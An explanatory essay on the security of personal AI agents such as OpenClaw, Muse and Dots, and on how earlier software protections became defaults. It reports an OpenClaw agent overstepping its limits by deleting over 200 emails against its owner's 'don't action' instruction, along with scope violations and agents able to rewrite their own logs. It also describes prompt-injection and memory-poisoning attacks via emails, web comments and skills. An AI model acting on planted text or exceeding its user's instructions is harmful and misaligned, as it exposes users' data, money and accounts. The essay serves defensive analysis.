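# Will guardrails and security standards for personal AI agents improve?

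## What personal AI agents do and what can go wrong

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts for one person through that person's accounts, files or devices, often without step-by-step supervision. A chatbot can answer a question about flights, but an agent can also book one by reading the user's mail to find the dates, filling in the airline's form in a browser and paying. Programmers had such tools by late 2025. The general public got them in the autumn of 2026, when Meta and OpenAI launched agents that need no technical skill to set up.

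The access that makes an agent useful also makes it dangerous. A program that can send email for its user can send the wrong email, or one that helps a criminal. Makers already offer protections, but these vary in strength, and some are off until the user turns them on in a settings menu. Whether stronger protections become standard depends partly on how agents work and partly on who has a reason to change them.

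### The loop

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) follows the programmer Simon Willison in defining an agent as a large language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A language model on its own only produces text. A tool is a program that the model can call by producing text in a fixed format, for example to search a mailbox, read a calendar, open a web page or run a command. Ordinary software around the model, called the runtime, reads that text, runs the tool and returns the result to the model.

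Pirch and colleagues describe the loop that OpenClaw and similar open-source agents run, and the commercial products appear to work similarly. The loop starts with a message from the user, a signal from another service or a timer going off. The runtime begins a message list with the request and the context the model will need, which includes standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, notes from memory and the recent conversation. The model receives the list and returns its next step. If that step is a tool call, the runtime executes it, adds the result to the end of the list and sends the list back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches a maximum number of steps.

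Memory and a scheduler let an agent work over weeks instead of minutes. OpenClaw's memory is a set of text files on the owner's machine. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the runtime loads these files at the start of every session and the agent rewrites them as it learns the owner's habits. The scheduler starts the loop at set times, so an agent can go through the calendar every morning without being asked each time. Users can also install skills, which are add-ons containing instructions, and sometimes code, that teach an agent a new task.

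### One request, step by step

Suppose a user types, "Book my trip to the Lisbon workshop. The dates are in my thread with Marta." The runtime adds the request to the message list, along with a note from memory that the user flies from Manchester and likes aisle seats. The model first outputs a tool call to search the mailbox for Marta's name. The runtime runs the search and appends the thread to the list. The list now contains private data. It also contains text that other people wrote, including Marta's messages and anything she forwarded or quoted.

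A calendar lookup confirms that the user is free. The model then calls the browser, and the runtime appends the text of an airline's page, a hotel's page and perhaps some guest reviews. Anyone on the internet may have written parts of this text. The agent selects a flight and a room, fills in the user's name, address and passport number, and reaches the payment form. Meta says its agent, Muse, stops here and asks the user to confirm. After the payment, the agent drafts a message to Marta with the arrival time, saves the hotel's name to memory and sets a timer to check the flight each morning, which restarts the loop with nobody watching.

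The risk arises well before the agent reaches the payment form. Once the mailbox search has returned, private data, untrusted text and the power to act are all present in one loop, and the browser then adds text from strangers. The model takes in the whole list as a single input. Pirch and colleagues examined four open-source agents and found that all four mix trusted and untrusted material this way. The standing instructions may well warn against orders found in web pages, but the warning is only text on the list, and later text can override it. Operating systems handle the equivalent problem with barriers that hold no matter what a program does, such as separate memory for each process.

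Removing one of the three ingredients reduces the risk considerably. OpenAI's agents, Dots, sometimes look through a user's connected apps for useful news before anyone has asked. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* reports that in this mode the agent can read content and save private notes, but its research tools cannot send messages to other people, change content in the connected apps or control a browser. The agent still handles private data and untrusted text together, but it has no means of acting on them immediately. However, its notes persist, and could in principle carry planted text into a later session when the agent has all its tools.

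### The main products

OpenClaw came first. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, started it as a hobby project in November 2025, and it was once called Clawdbot. Users give it orders through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Vindobona's *From Vienna to Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that Steinberger has admitted putting trust ahead of security in the early work. He joined OpenAI in February 2026. In *OpenClaw, OpenAI and the future*, he promised that the project would move to a foundation and stay open source. His next aim was to build an agent that even his mother could use, which he thought would take much more work on safety.

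OpenClaw is self-hosted, meaning users install and configure it on their own machines or rented servers, so its users are hard to count. Wang and colleagues cite more than 220,000 deployed copies and call it the most widely deployed personal agent of early 2026. OpenClaw's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, had passed 360,000 stars by May, but stars measure interest rather than use.

Muse and Dots are hosted agents. They run on the provider's computers, each in its own virtual machine, so the provider can change their protections for everyone at once. Meta introduced Muse on 8 September 2026 as an app and inside WhatsApp, and most of what it does is free. The Business Times' *Meta’s new Muse AI app tops charts, draws strong reviews* reported an estimate by the market-research firm Sensor Tower of 902,000 downloads in the first six days. Infobae's *Muse, app de IA de Meta, superó los 10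 millones de descargas* (2026) reported that the firm's figure had reached 10.9 million by the fortieth day, when the app was available only in the United States and Canada.

Most people who had downloaded Muse were not using the app on 16 October, when Sensor Tower counted 2.5 million daily users. Still, 23% of its American users were active two weeks after first trying it, compared with 16% for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok combined. The download figures leave out people who use Muse only inside WhatsApp.

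OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September 2026 for subscribers to its Pro and Business Premium plans. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, dated 2 December, announced that the company was extending them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide and opening them to users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). The subscriber figure is a rough ceiling on how many people could have a dot today, but it doesn't show how many have made one. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* names Google's Gemini Spark as a competitor, and The Indian Express adds Microsoft's Autopilot, SpaceXAI's Grok Bot and a product called Instinct.

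### What goes wrong

An agent can do harm because an outsider has misled it, because it has made a mistake or gone beyond its task, or because its user gave it more access than they meant to. Distinguishing these causes helps when judging a protection. For example, a filter that catches hostile emails does not stop an agent from losing track of an instruction.

The attacker's method is prompt injection, which means planting text in something an agent reads, such as a web page or email, that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. On the Lisbon trip, a hotel review might contain a line directing AI assistants to forward the guest's recent mail to some address. Security researchers demonstrated a version of this on ChatGPT in 2025. The user asked it to go through the day's emails and find information about the process for new employees. One email looked like a project update but contained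 instructions to look up an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance" system, with an assurance that the assistant had full authority to do so. @IT's *ChatGPTを「AIへのプロンプトインジェクションは防げない」前提で守る方法* (2026), citing OpenAI's own account, reports that ChatGPT followed the email's instructions in half of the trials. OpenAI compares such attacks to the tricks that fraudsters play on customer-service staff, and it advises designers to expect some attacks to succeed and to limit the damage.

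If an agent has memory, an attacker can plant false information that causes harm in a later session. Wang and colleagues gave an OpenClaw agent live connections to Gmail and the payment service Stripe. They planted false entries in its files in one session, then triggered the harm with a new prompt in another. A made-up note about the owner's business habits, for instance, could make an unauthorised payment look routine. An owner who discovers a strange refund may have no reason to connect it with something the agent read the week before.

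Agents can also cause damage without an attacker. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, whose job is to make AI systems do what people intend, was trying out OpenClaw on her email. After it had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, she connected it to her main inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). The agent deleted more than 200 emails. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Yue described watching it "speedrun deleting your inbox". She could not stop it from her phone and had to rush to the computer it was running on.

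LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* places the failure during compaction, a step in which the runtime replaces older parts of an overlong message list with a summary. If that is right, the large inbox filled the list and the summary most likely left out Yue's condition, so the model continued the task without it. This would also explain why the trial gave no warning, since a smaller inbox might never have triggered compaction. The published accounts rest on Yue's own posts, and headlines about an "entire inbox" imply more emails than TechBriefly reports. Either way, the safeguard was weak because Yue's rule was a sentence in the agent's context and nothing outside the model enforced it.

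Commercial agents can also violate scope, meaning that they do more than the user authorised. In OpenAI's tests before launch, Dots committed some moderate scope violations but no severe ones, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s Dots can act on your behalf*.

An agent can stay within its settings and still have more access than the user realised. Dots share their app permissions with ChatGPT and OpenAI's other work tools, so someone who linked a mailbox to ChatGPT in the spring to summarise one thread may find that a dot created in December can read the mailbox too. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* warns readers about this and adds that a privacy instruction does not restrict a dot's access. Disconnecting the mailbox stops new reading but leaves whatever the dot has already saved. Users cannot yet delete single memories. They must delete the dot to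 clear what it has retained, as Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports. Excess access also makes every other failure more harmful, because an attacker who plants an instruction can steal only what the agent can reach.

### Guardrails, defaults and standards

A guardrail is any measure that limits what an agent can do or makes a harmful action less likely. It can be built into the model, for example by training the model to ignore instructions in web pages, or added outside it, for example with software that holds every outgoing email until the user confirms it. A secure default is a protective setting that is on unless the user turns it off. A standard is a written set of requirements, shared by several makers, that anyone with the means can use to check a product.

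A guardrail can exist without being a default or part of a standard, as OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT shows. The mode disables tools that an attacker could use to extract data, and it restricts browsing to stored copies of pages so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network. These limits apply whatever text the model has read. When OpenAI introduced the mode in February 2026, it was optional for organisations and an administrator had to enable it (Help Net Security, *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks*, 2026). Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection*, described a further rollout in June as meant for the small set of users who might need it. The mode stays off unless someone switches it on. An obvious reason is that it prevents agents from doing tasks that need live pages, such as booking a flight.

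Self-hosted agents have a similar gap. Pirch and colleagues found that many protections in OpenClaw and related agents cover only some attack routes or need extra configuration, and that running such an agent securely takes detailed knowledge of the system. A newcomer who keeps the default settings is therefore much less protected than an expert, who can close many of the holes.

Muse's request for confirmation before a purchase is a secure default, because new users get it without doing anything. It is not a standard, because Meta wrote the rule for its own product, and its launch announcement cites no shared requirements that rivals must also meet. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* explains that Dots come with OpenAI's built-in rules about when to ask, and that users can add their own. Customers have no common way to tell whether one company's rules are better than the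 other's. A standard might require every personal agent to obtain confirmation before it deletes more than ten emails, and specify a test that an outside laboratory could run on any agent. If the standard required only that the setting exist, makers could still ship it switched off.

Defaults can also shift towards more access. When Dots launched in September, Search Engine Journal reported that the beta for large organisations on ChatGPT's Enterprise plan was off by default. Nine weeks later, OpenAI announced that Dots were on by default for those customers.

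## What would count as improvement, and the argument that it will come

Improvement in agents could mean that their default protections get stronger, that makers converge on a shared standard so customers can compare agents, or that users lose less money, data and privacy. Each of these can happen without the others.

Stronger defaults are the easiest improvement to check, because anyone can open a new account and see what the agent does without asking permission. Defaults matter because most users never change them, as Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*. Nobody has yet built an agent that resists every attack, so the practical test is whether new users today get more protection than new users did a year ago.

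Meta and OpenAI could each strengthen their defaults every few months without ever agreeing on a shared standard, with a test that both must pass. They could also agree on a standard so lenient that their existing products already meet it.

Harm matters most to users and is the hardest to measure. Total losses can rise because more people use agents, even while each person's risk falls.

### An invented example

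The figures in this example are invented. In the first year, personal agents read 10,000 emails, web pages and documents with hostile instructions planted in them. The attacks work 10% of the time, so 1,000 succeed. A few years later, makers have cut the success rate tenfold, to 1%. But attackers have noticed how many people now use agents, and the agents read 500,000 hostile texts, fifty times as many. Successful attacks therefore rise fivefold, to 5,000.

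The total harm is a product of three quantities:

*harm = hostile texts read × attack success rate × average loss per successful attack*

The makers in the example could truthfully advertise a tenfold improvement, but whether a typical user is safer depends on how many users the 5,000 attacks are spread across. If the number of users grew fivefold, the average risk of a successful attack stayed the same. If it grew twentyfold, the risk fell by three-quarters. The average loss matters too, since a hijacked agent with a $50 spending limit can do less damage than one with free use of a credit card.

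Nobody knows how fast hostile text is growing, but Google has measured part of it. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive with monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages, for phrases typical of planted instructions. They used an AI model to sort the results by intent and reviewed them by hand. They found pranks, attempts to make AI assistants promote a business, and instructions for agents to stay away. They also found attempts to steal data or delete files, but these were crude, and many looked like experiments by individual site owners.

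Still, the malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace it would take about three and a half years to grow fiftyfold, but a single three-month rise is weak evidence for that projection. The scan also counted only pages, not how often agents read them, which increases as more people use agents.

### The argument from history

The case for optimism rests on what happened to earlier consumer software. Project VAIL's *The Security Evolution of Core Technologies* covers personal computers, email, websites, messaging and search. Each started with few protections and gained more as attacks increased, and the article concludes that "AI shouldn't be any different".

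Ryan Hurst, who worked on Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser in the 1990s, describes a similar cycle in Unmitigated Risk's *Talent Isn't a Security Strategy*. Companies first rush to compete on features and let security problems pile up. Then an incident forces them to change, and eventually they compete on security. In August 2025, Hurst thought AI agents were at the stage where problems pile up.

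The argument can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. Earlier consumer software shipped with weak protection and later gained secure defaults.
2. Identifiable pressures caused this change, such as attacks, customer demand and regulation.
3. The same pressures act on the makers of personal agents.
4. Makers can build the protections that agents need without removing what makes agents useful.

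Therefore, the default protections of personal agents will get stronger.

This conclusion covers only defaults. To conclude that users will be safer, we must also assume that stronger protections will reduce harm faster than new attacks and riskier uses increase it. In the invented example, that assumption is false unless the number of users grows more than fivefold or the average loss falls. Predicting a shared standard would also require its own premise, for instance that buyers or regulators will insist on comparable test results. The argument also gives no date, so the change could take fifteen years even if all four premises are true.

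### Does the pattern carry over?

A list like Project VAIL's makes premise 1 look stronger than it is, because the list contains only technologies that became hugely successful. A fairer test would take the most popular consumer products of some past year, including cheap home routers and internet-connected cameras, and count how many had secure defaults ten years after attacks on them became common. If most did not, premise 1 would be false as a general rule.

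Gains can also be temporary. Hurst, replying to a reader, adds that companies later cut back their security processes under pressure to move faster. The people who remember the last round of attacks retire, and companies repeat old mistakes in new forms.

Premise 2 is a claim about causes, so the order of events could refute it. If defaults mostly tightened before serious attacks began, or tightened just as much in products that nobody attacked, something else was probably responsible, such as a fall in the cost of protection. Project VAIL gives a cause for each technology, such as spam for email and online shopping for the web, but little evidence that these causes were decisive.

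Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, are more specific, matching individual operating-system protections to the threats that prompted them. Digital signatures, for example, were a response to tampering with software on its way to the user. They also point out that operating-system designers came to assume any program might be hostile, while agent makers have treated the model as a cooperative component.

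The main worry about premise 3 is that competition pushes companies the other way. Eric Lawrence, who works on security at Microsoft, argues in text/plain's *AI Injection Attacks* that companies keep giving agents more power because each fears losing the market to a less cautious rival. He compares this to the United States building a thousand nuclear missiles because it had greatly overestimated the Soviet arsenal.

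Hurst's experience suggests that a race may delay protection without preventing it. Microsoft was racing Netscape when it let websites use powerful parts of Windows through a technology called ActiveX, and it adopted stricter engineering practices after a series of painful incidents. A widely reported theft through a popular agent would count against premise 3 if, over the following year, users stayed, regulators did nothing and no maker changed a default. Some of the pressures may be weaker for self-hosted agents, since a project that gives its software away has no sales to lose.

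### The Windows 95 comparison

The sharpest disagreement is about premise 4, that agents can be protected without becoming less useful. Steve Newman raised the problem in 2025 in Second Thoughts' *We’re In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security*.

Windows 95 had to remain compatible with design decisions from MS-DOS, Microsoft's operating system of the early 1980s. In practice, any program could do anything to any data on the machine, and developers relied on this. Restricting this access would have broken thousands of programs, so Microsoft and the antivirus companies blocked attacks one technique at a time. For example, early viruses added their code to the end of a program file, so antivirus tools began checking for files that had grown. The Chernobyl virus got around this by hiding in unused gaps inside the file. Newman cites an estimate that it infected sixty million computers.

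Microsoft never fixed this weakness in Windows 95. Instead, it moved users and applications to a different line of operating systems, Windows NT. The move took until Windows XP became mainstream in the 2000s. Many other security holes remained, and in 2002 Bill Gates wrote a memo telling staff to put security ahead of new features.

Newman thinks agents, like Windows 95, are insecure because the flexibility that makes them useful to their owners also makes them useful to attackers. He cites 14 attacks that researchers demonstrated against assistants powered by Google's Gemini, some of which needed only a calendar invitation. In another test, researchers hid instructions in a Reddit comment as white text on a white background. When they asked Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to summarise the page, it generated a temporary password for the simulated victim's account and shared it with the attacker.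 Makers of agents have responded much as antivirus companies did, by adding filters for the tricks they know about.

Windows did become much more secure, but Microsoft had an advantage that agent makers lack. Newman argues that in 1995 computer scientists already knew how to design a secure operating system, and the challenge was to move everyone onto one. Microsoft had been selling Windows NT since 1993. He writes that nobody knows how to build the equivalent for AI, "even in principle".

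Newman qualifies this slightly in a footnote, where he mentions good research on secure agents but says every technique so far either seriously restricts how people can use the agent or makes attacks harder without making them impossible. If he is right, agent makers have no equivalent of Windows NT to move to.

Newman knew of no such attacks outside researchers' tests, but he expected them to come sooner than viruses, which took 10 to 15 years to become a serious problem for personal computers. He was right. Pirch and colleagues report that in February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills for OpenClaw. Attackers, at least, are now putting pressure on agent makers, as premise 3 requires.

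### The reply from operating-system security

Pirch and colleagues do not mention Newman, but their paper works as a reply to him. An operating system should stay secure even when a user falls for a phishing email or installs malicious code. They propose treating the language model like that user, who will sometimes be fooled, and putting the protections in the software around it.

Many established defences then carry over. Makers can adopt network traffic filters and sandboxing, which confines a program to a limited set of files and connections, with little change. Other defences need adapting. For example, operating systems keep each process's memory separate, and an agent could similarly run each tool with only the data that the tool needs.

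A processor can mark part of its memory as data, so that nothing stored there can run as code. This important defence has no equivalent in a language model, which reads data and instructions as one input. Even so, Pirch and colleagues think meaningful progress is "within reach". Each of the four agents they tested had only some of the available protections, so combining them in one agent would help without any new research.

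The two positions are closer than they look. Newman asks for an agent that is secure by design, while Pirch and colleagues offer one with fewer weaknesses. Fewer weaknesses would be enough for defaults to get stronger, but might not make users safer, because attackers will look for those that remain.

The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, held a workshop on secure AI agents in 2025. Christodorescu and colleagues, who wrote the workshop's report, take a position between the two. They agree with Pirch and colleagues that training the model to behave well is not enough, and they want fixed barriers around it. But they describe four obstacles, which the Lisbon booking can illustrate.

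One measure of improvement is reliability. Security engineers normally build on components that behave the same way every time. If a language model decides which actions to allow and gets it right 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the other 1%.

Another is that an agent's permissions depend on its task. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent booking the Lisbon trip needs access to Marta's thread and a few travel sites, but a minute later the user may ask for something else. The software must then work out new permissions while text from strangers is still in the agent's context.

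It is also hard to know where to put the checks. Suppose the user wants the agent to share their passport number only with the airline. Software that sees only clicks and keystrokes will struggle to enforce this, because a click on "Submit" looks much the same on every site.

The last obstacle is that agents should sometimes follow instructions they find. A hotel's page might tell guests to enter their arrival time in the comments box, and the user would want the agent to do so. A filter that blocked every instruction on a web page would block this one too.

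Christodorescu and colleagues examined 11 attacks on real systems and concluded that traditional techniques can stop some attacks, while others require new research. They call building a provable defence on an unreliable component "perhaps impossible". Lawrence notes that an agent sealed off from the user's data and accounts is safe but cannot book a table, order flowers or email a reminder to the user's wife.

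Li and colleagues have since taken 116 operating-system mechanisms from standard textbooks and looked for an equivalent of each in AI agents, mainly coding agents, which Pirch and colleagues had left out. Only 11 were present in essentially the same form, and 65 were missing. The researchers reached most of these verdicts by analyzing documentation and design, but when they tested 25 of the mechanisms, only two verdicts changed.

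Many of the missing protections are familiar, such as limits on memory use and signatures on add-ons, so makers could strengthen their defaults considerably without a breakthrough. Some problems are harder to fix. For example, an agent can rewrite its own activity log, so investigators cannot rely on the log until makers move it out of the agent's reach. The count also leaves out the model itself, so it does not cover the model's confusion of data with instructions, which is the basis of Newman's objection.

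Premise 4 would look false if makers kept releasing stronger protections that stopped agents from doing ordinary tasks, and most users switched the protections off. It would also look false if, despite years of work on defences, every agent that could still do ordinary tasks, such as booking a trip, remained as easy to hijack as before.

### From stronger defaults to less harm

Conventional cybersecurity shows that software can improve while harm grows. *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* (Healey and Jain, 2025) distinguishes between the threat posed by attackers, the vulnerability of systems and the consequences for victims. On vulnerability, it cites a finding by the software-testing company Veracode that the share of applications free of the best-known types of web flaw rose from 32% in 2020 to 52% in 2025. On consequences, the research firm Cyentia found that companies report 6.5 times as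 many incidents each quarter as in 2008, and that the median loss per incident is about 15 times as high.

Since 2008, the largest companies have become a third less likely to have a security incident, while small businesses have become twice as likely to have one. A plausible reason is that large companies can afford security staff. If so, secure defaults matter most to the people and businesses that can't, including nearly everyone with a personal agent.

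Losses reported to the FBI, mostly by Americans, rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to almost $20.9 billion in 2025, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) shows that complaints rose much less, from 791,790 to 1,008,597. The average loss per complaint therefore roughly quadrupled, from about $5,300 to $20,700.

Losses might have been higher without better software, so these figures do not show that it failed. The largest category in 2025, at nearly $8.65 billion, was investment fraud, in which criminals typically persuade people to hand over money themselves, and a well-protected phone does little to stop that. If agent makers block the easy attacks, criminals could similarly move to whatever the defaults do not cover. Google says that planted instructions are not a problem that you "solve" and move on from.

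The clearest evidence against the further premise would be if losses per active user rose after the main products had strengthened their defaults. Detecting this would require counts of agent incidents and of people using agents, because general cybercrime totals don't separate agent incidents from other fraud.

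## How earlier protections came to be switched on by default

The best way to test premises 1 and 2 is to compare the dates of attacks with the dates when defaults changed. If insecure products usually gain secure defaults, and attacks are the reason, defaults should tighten soon after people get hurt. We can check this with five protections that many people now have by default: the Windows firewall, automatic updates, the blocking of macros in Office documents, encrypted web traffic, and a second step at login.

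The measure here is the adoption lag, the time between the first widespread harm from a weakness and the date when the main products had a protection against it on by default. The starting date is often debatable, and choosing a different one changes the lag for the firewall and for macros by two years or more.

### The Windows firewall

A firewall blocks network traffic that the computer did not request. Windows XP included one when it went on sale in October 2001, but it was off by default. To turn it on, the owner had to find and tick a checkbox on the Advanced tab of each connection's properties (Microsoft, 2004). According to eWeek's *Windows XP SP2*, many users never noticed the firewall. Those who turned it on could no longer share a printer unless they knew how to open specific ports by hand.

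Bill Gates wrote in a January 2002 memo that products should "emphasize security right out of the box" and that customers should get fixes automatically (reprinted in full in The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security*, 2002). Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* traces the memo to a run of attacks that included Code Red, Nimda and "I Love You". An analyst quoted in Swoyer's *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (2002) said customers had also been complaining loudly for some time. Yet the firewall was still off by default in Windows XP's first service pack, a large free update that Microsoft released in September 2002.

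The Blaster worm began to spread on Monday 11 August 2003. It got in through a programming error in Windows, and its victims did not have to click on anything. By Thursday Microsoft had decided to start shipping Windows XP with its firewall on. *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm* (Bekker, 2003) reports that Steven Lipner, the company's director of security strategy, told The New York Times about the change. Lipner still thought that leaving the firewall off had been "probably the right decision when we shipped XP". Russ Cooper, who ran a security mailing list and had long criticised Microsoft, wrote that the company had never before changed the defaults of an existing product.

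The new default reached users a year later, in August 2004, with Service Pack 2. By then Blaster had infected at least 8 million computers, counting only those whose owners used Microsoft's cleaning tool. Microsoft's update service had found the worm on more than 16 million, according to TechSpot's *Blaster worm could have infected over 8 million PCs*. Large customers were hit too. Government Executive's *Blindsided* (2004) reports that Welchia, another worm from August 2003, infected 100,000 of the 400,000 computers on the US Navy and Marine Corps intranet.

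The lag from Blaster is therefore one year. But eWeek points out that the firewall would also have stopped Nimda, which spread in September 2001, and the lag from Nimda is three years.

Some applications would "simply not run" with Service Pack 2, according to Microsoft's *Security and Windows XP Service Pack 2*, and a US government alert, CISA's *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004), advised users to back up their data before installing the update. But Microsoft had removed some of the reasons for leaving the firewall off. The new version of the firewall came with ready-made exceptions for file and printer sharing, let users exempt a program by name instead of by port number, and let administrators set the rules for a whole company at once.

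Microsoft measured the results with a tool that removes malicious software from Windows computers. *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* (Naraine, 2005) reports that 79% of the Blaster copies the tool removed were on the original XP, 21% were on Service Pack 1 and almost none were on Service Pack 2. Service Pack 2 was common, as Microsoft had distributed over 218 million copies by July 2005. Microsoft also said that Service Pack 2 users were 13 to 15 times less likely than users of earlier XP versions to catch some of the most common malware (Internet News, *Has Microsoft Made Security Strides?*, 2005).

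These are the vendor's own figures, and they don't isolate the firewall's effect. The service pack made many other changes, and the people who installed it may have been more careful in general.

The advantage also seems to have shrunk. Rains, in *The Microsoft Security Intelligence Report*, compares both versions of XP with Windows Vista for the first half of 2007. Together, the comparisons imply that Service Pack 2 machines had about a fifth as many infections as machines with the original XP. The 2007 data cover more kinds of malware, so the two ratios are not strictly comparable, but attackers had adapted. Rains reports that they relied increasingly on tricking people, which a firewall does little to prevent.

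Network worms also persisted. In January 2009, Conficker infected millions of computers. *Millions Hit with Windows Worm as Infection Spreads* (Prince, 2009) cites an estimate of about 9 million. The worm exploited a flaw in Windows file and printer sharing, for which the firewall had a ready-made exception.

### Automatic updates

Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that Blaster exploited in mid-July 2003, about four weeks before the worm appeared. Every computer that installed the fix in time was safe from the worm, even without a firewall. The second missing default was therefore automatic installation of fixes.

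Most people at the time also got their browser fixes this way, because Internet Explorer received them through the Windows update service. Automatic updating was still optional. CISA's August 2004 alert urged users to turn it on, and Microsoft's installer encouraged them to. Jason Garms, a Microsoft manager, told Naraine that the "vast majority" of Service Pack 2 users had done so by late 2005.

Google's Chrome browser went further when it came out in 2008, installing its own updates in the background without asking. That was five years after the Blaster worm, though the lag is a rough figure because Chrome was a new product with few users. Chrome also had an easier start than Windows because it had no existing customers who were used to an older default.

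Automatic updating makes it harder for organisations to test a fix before it reaches their machines. Microsoft's *Improving Resiliency with Windows XP Service Pack 2* acknowledges that some organisations need to test fixes first, and that users often ignored security features for fear that "something might break".

The clearest measured effect is how fast a maker can deliver a new default. *Get-Out-the-SP2 Effort Continues at Microsoft* (Bekker, 2005) reports that 170 million people had received Service Pack 2 through automatic download by February 2005, six months after its release. That figure doesn't show how much harm the new default prevents.

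In December 2005 Microsoft's tool was still removing about 500 copies of Blaster a day. Garms believed that most were reinfections, which happened when people reinstalled Windows from their original discs and brought back the unpatched version. Self-hosted agents, unlike hosted ones, have a similar problem, since an owner can keep running an old copy for years.

### Macros in Office documents

A macro is a small program stored inside a document. An accountant might use one to reformat a spreadsheet with a click, and a criminal can use one to install malware. The first macro virus to spread widely, Concept, appeared in 1995 and did little damage. In 1999, Melissa emailed itself to people in the victim's address book and overloaded company mail servers.

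For years, Microsoft Office's main defence against malicious macros was a warning bar with a button to enable them. Criminals wrote documents that persuaded people to click it. From 2016 companies could block macros in files from the internet, but an administrator had to set the policy. IT Brew's *After some block and forth, Microsoft stops Office macros by default* (2022) reports that early in 2022 attackers used macro-enabled Word documents or zipped scripts to gain entry in 82% of the incidents that the security company Expel classed as leading towards ransomware.

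Microsoft announced in February 2022 that it would block Office macros from the web by default. Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default* (2022) reports that Microsoft began the change, reversed it "based on feedback", and resumed it on 27 July. Companies on the slowest update schedule got the block in January 2023, and users of Project, Microsoft's planning program, got it in August 2024. The July 2022 rollout came 27 years after the Concept virus and 23 years after Melissa.

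The block depends on a label, the Mark of the Web, that Windows attaches to files from the internet. According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, when someone opens a labelled file, Office checks, in order, whether the file is in a folder that the user or company trusts, whether its macros carry a trusted publisher's signature, and whether a company policy applies. If none of these checks determines the outcome and the user has not approved the file before, Office blocks the macros. The new warning has no enable button, so a user who needs the macros must open the file's properties and tick "Unblock".

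This stopped some legitimate documents from working, including files on certain shared company drives. Microsoft told organisations to find out which departments relied on macros and arrange exceptions for them. One Sophos reader complained that the change punished people who help their colleagues, since they now had to email a macro as text with a page of instructions.

Attackers reacted quickly. The security company Proofpoint counted just under 70 attack campaigns using the main type of macro in October 2021 and just over 21 in June 2022, according to Computer Weekly. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) reports that campaigns using disk images, compressed archives and Windows shortcut files rose by nearly 175% over the same months. Some of these formats let attackers avoid the new check, because Windows labels an archive that arrives from the internet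 but does not always pass the label on to the document inside.

Most of the fall came before Microsoft's main rollout, so attackers were probably responding to the announcement and early tests. Proofpoint counted campaigns, so its figures don't show whether fewer people lost money or data. The figures do show that a default can block one method of attack while attackers move to another within months.

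### Encrypted web traffic

When a browser loads a page over plain HTTP, anyone on the network path, such as the operator of a café's Wi-Fi, can read or alter it. HTTPS encrypts the traffic and checks that the site is the one named in the address. A browser can use HTTPS only if the site's owner has set it up.

October 2010 is a reasonable starting point for the harm, although no outbreak like Blaster marks it. That month, a free browser add-on called Firesheep let anyone on an open Wi-Fi network take over other people's logged-in accounts. Firesheep showed how easy the attack was, but not how many people it had harmed.

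*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chrome loaded between 30% and 45% of pages over HTTPS in 2015. By about 2020 the share was between 95% and 99%, and it has barely changed since. Two changes probably helped. In 2015 Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, began giving website owners free certificates and software that installed them automatically. From 2018 Chrome labelled every plain HTTP page "Not secure", which gave owners a reason to use a certificate.

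The label did little for the person browsing because it was easy to miss and appeared only after the connection, when an attacker might already have acted. In 2022 Google added a setting that makes Chrome ask before opening an insecure site, but left it off by default. The Chrome team wanted to turn it on for everyone eventually, but wrote in a post quoted by OSnews' *Chrome* that the web "isn't quite ready".

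Google worried that if a few pages in every hundred triggered a warning, users would see warnings constantly and get annoyed. Chrome therefore warns about each site once, and warns again only if the user hasn't visited it for at least two weeks. It also exempts addresses on private networks, such as the settings page of a home router. In a trial with these limits, the median user saw less than one warning a week.

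In April 2026, Google turned on Chrome's warning for HTTP sites for more than a billion users who had chosen extra protection. On 21 October it announced that the warning was on for everyone, according to ITmedia's *Chromeで「HTTPサイトにつなぐと警告」が標準に* (2026). This came 16 years after Firesheep, a browser extension that let people hijack accounts over open Wi-Fi. Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026) reports that nearly 95% of desktop users see no warning in a given week, and that Google believes Chrome is the first browser to turn on such warnings by default.

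Most of the burden falls on old websites. Scripting News (2026), a long-running blog, objects that Chrome now warns readers away from a harmless piece written in 2000, when HTTP was the norm. Converting an archive is hard because a secure page can't freely include insecure material, so the owner also has to convert or replace everything the old pages load from elsewhere, as Scripting News' *Let me say this* (2026) explains.

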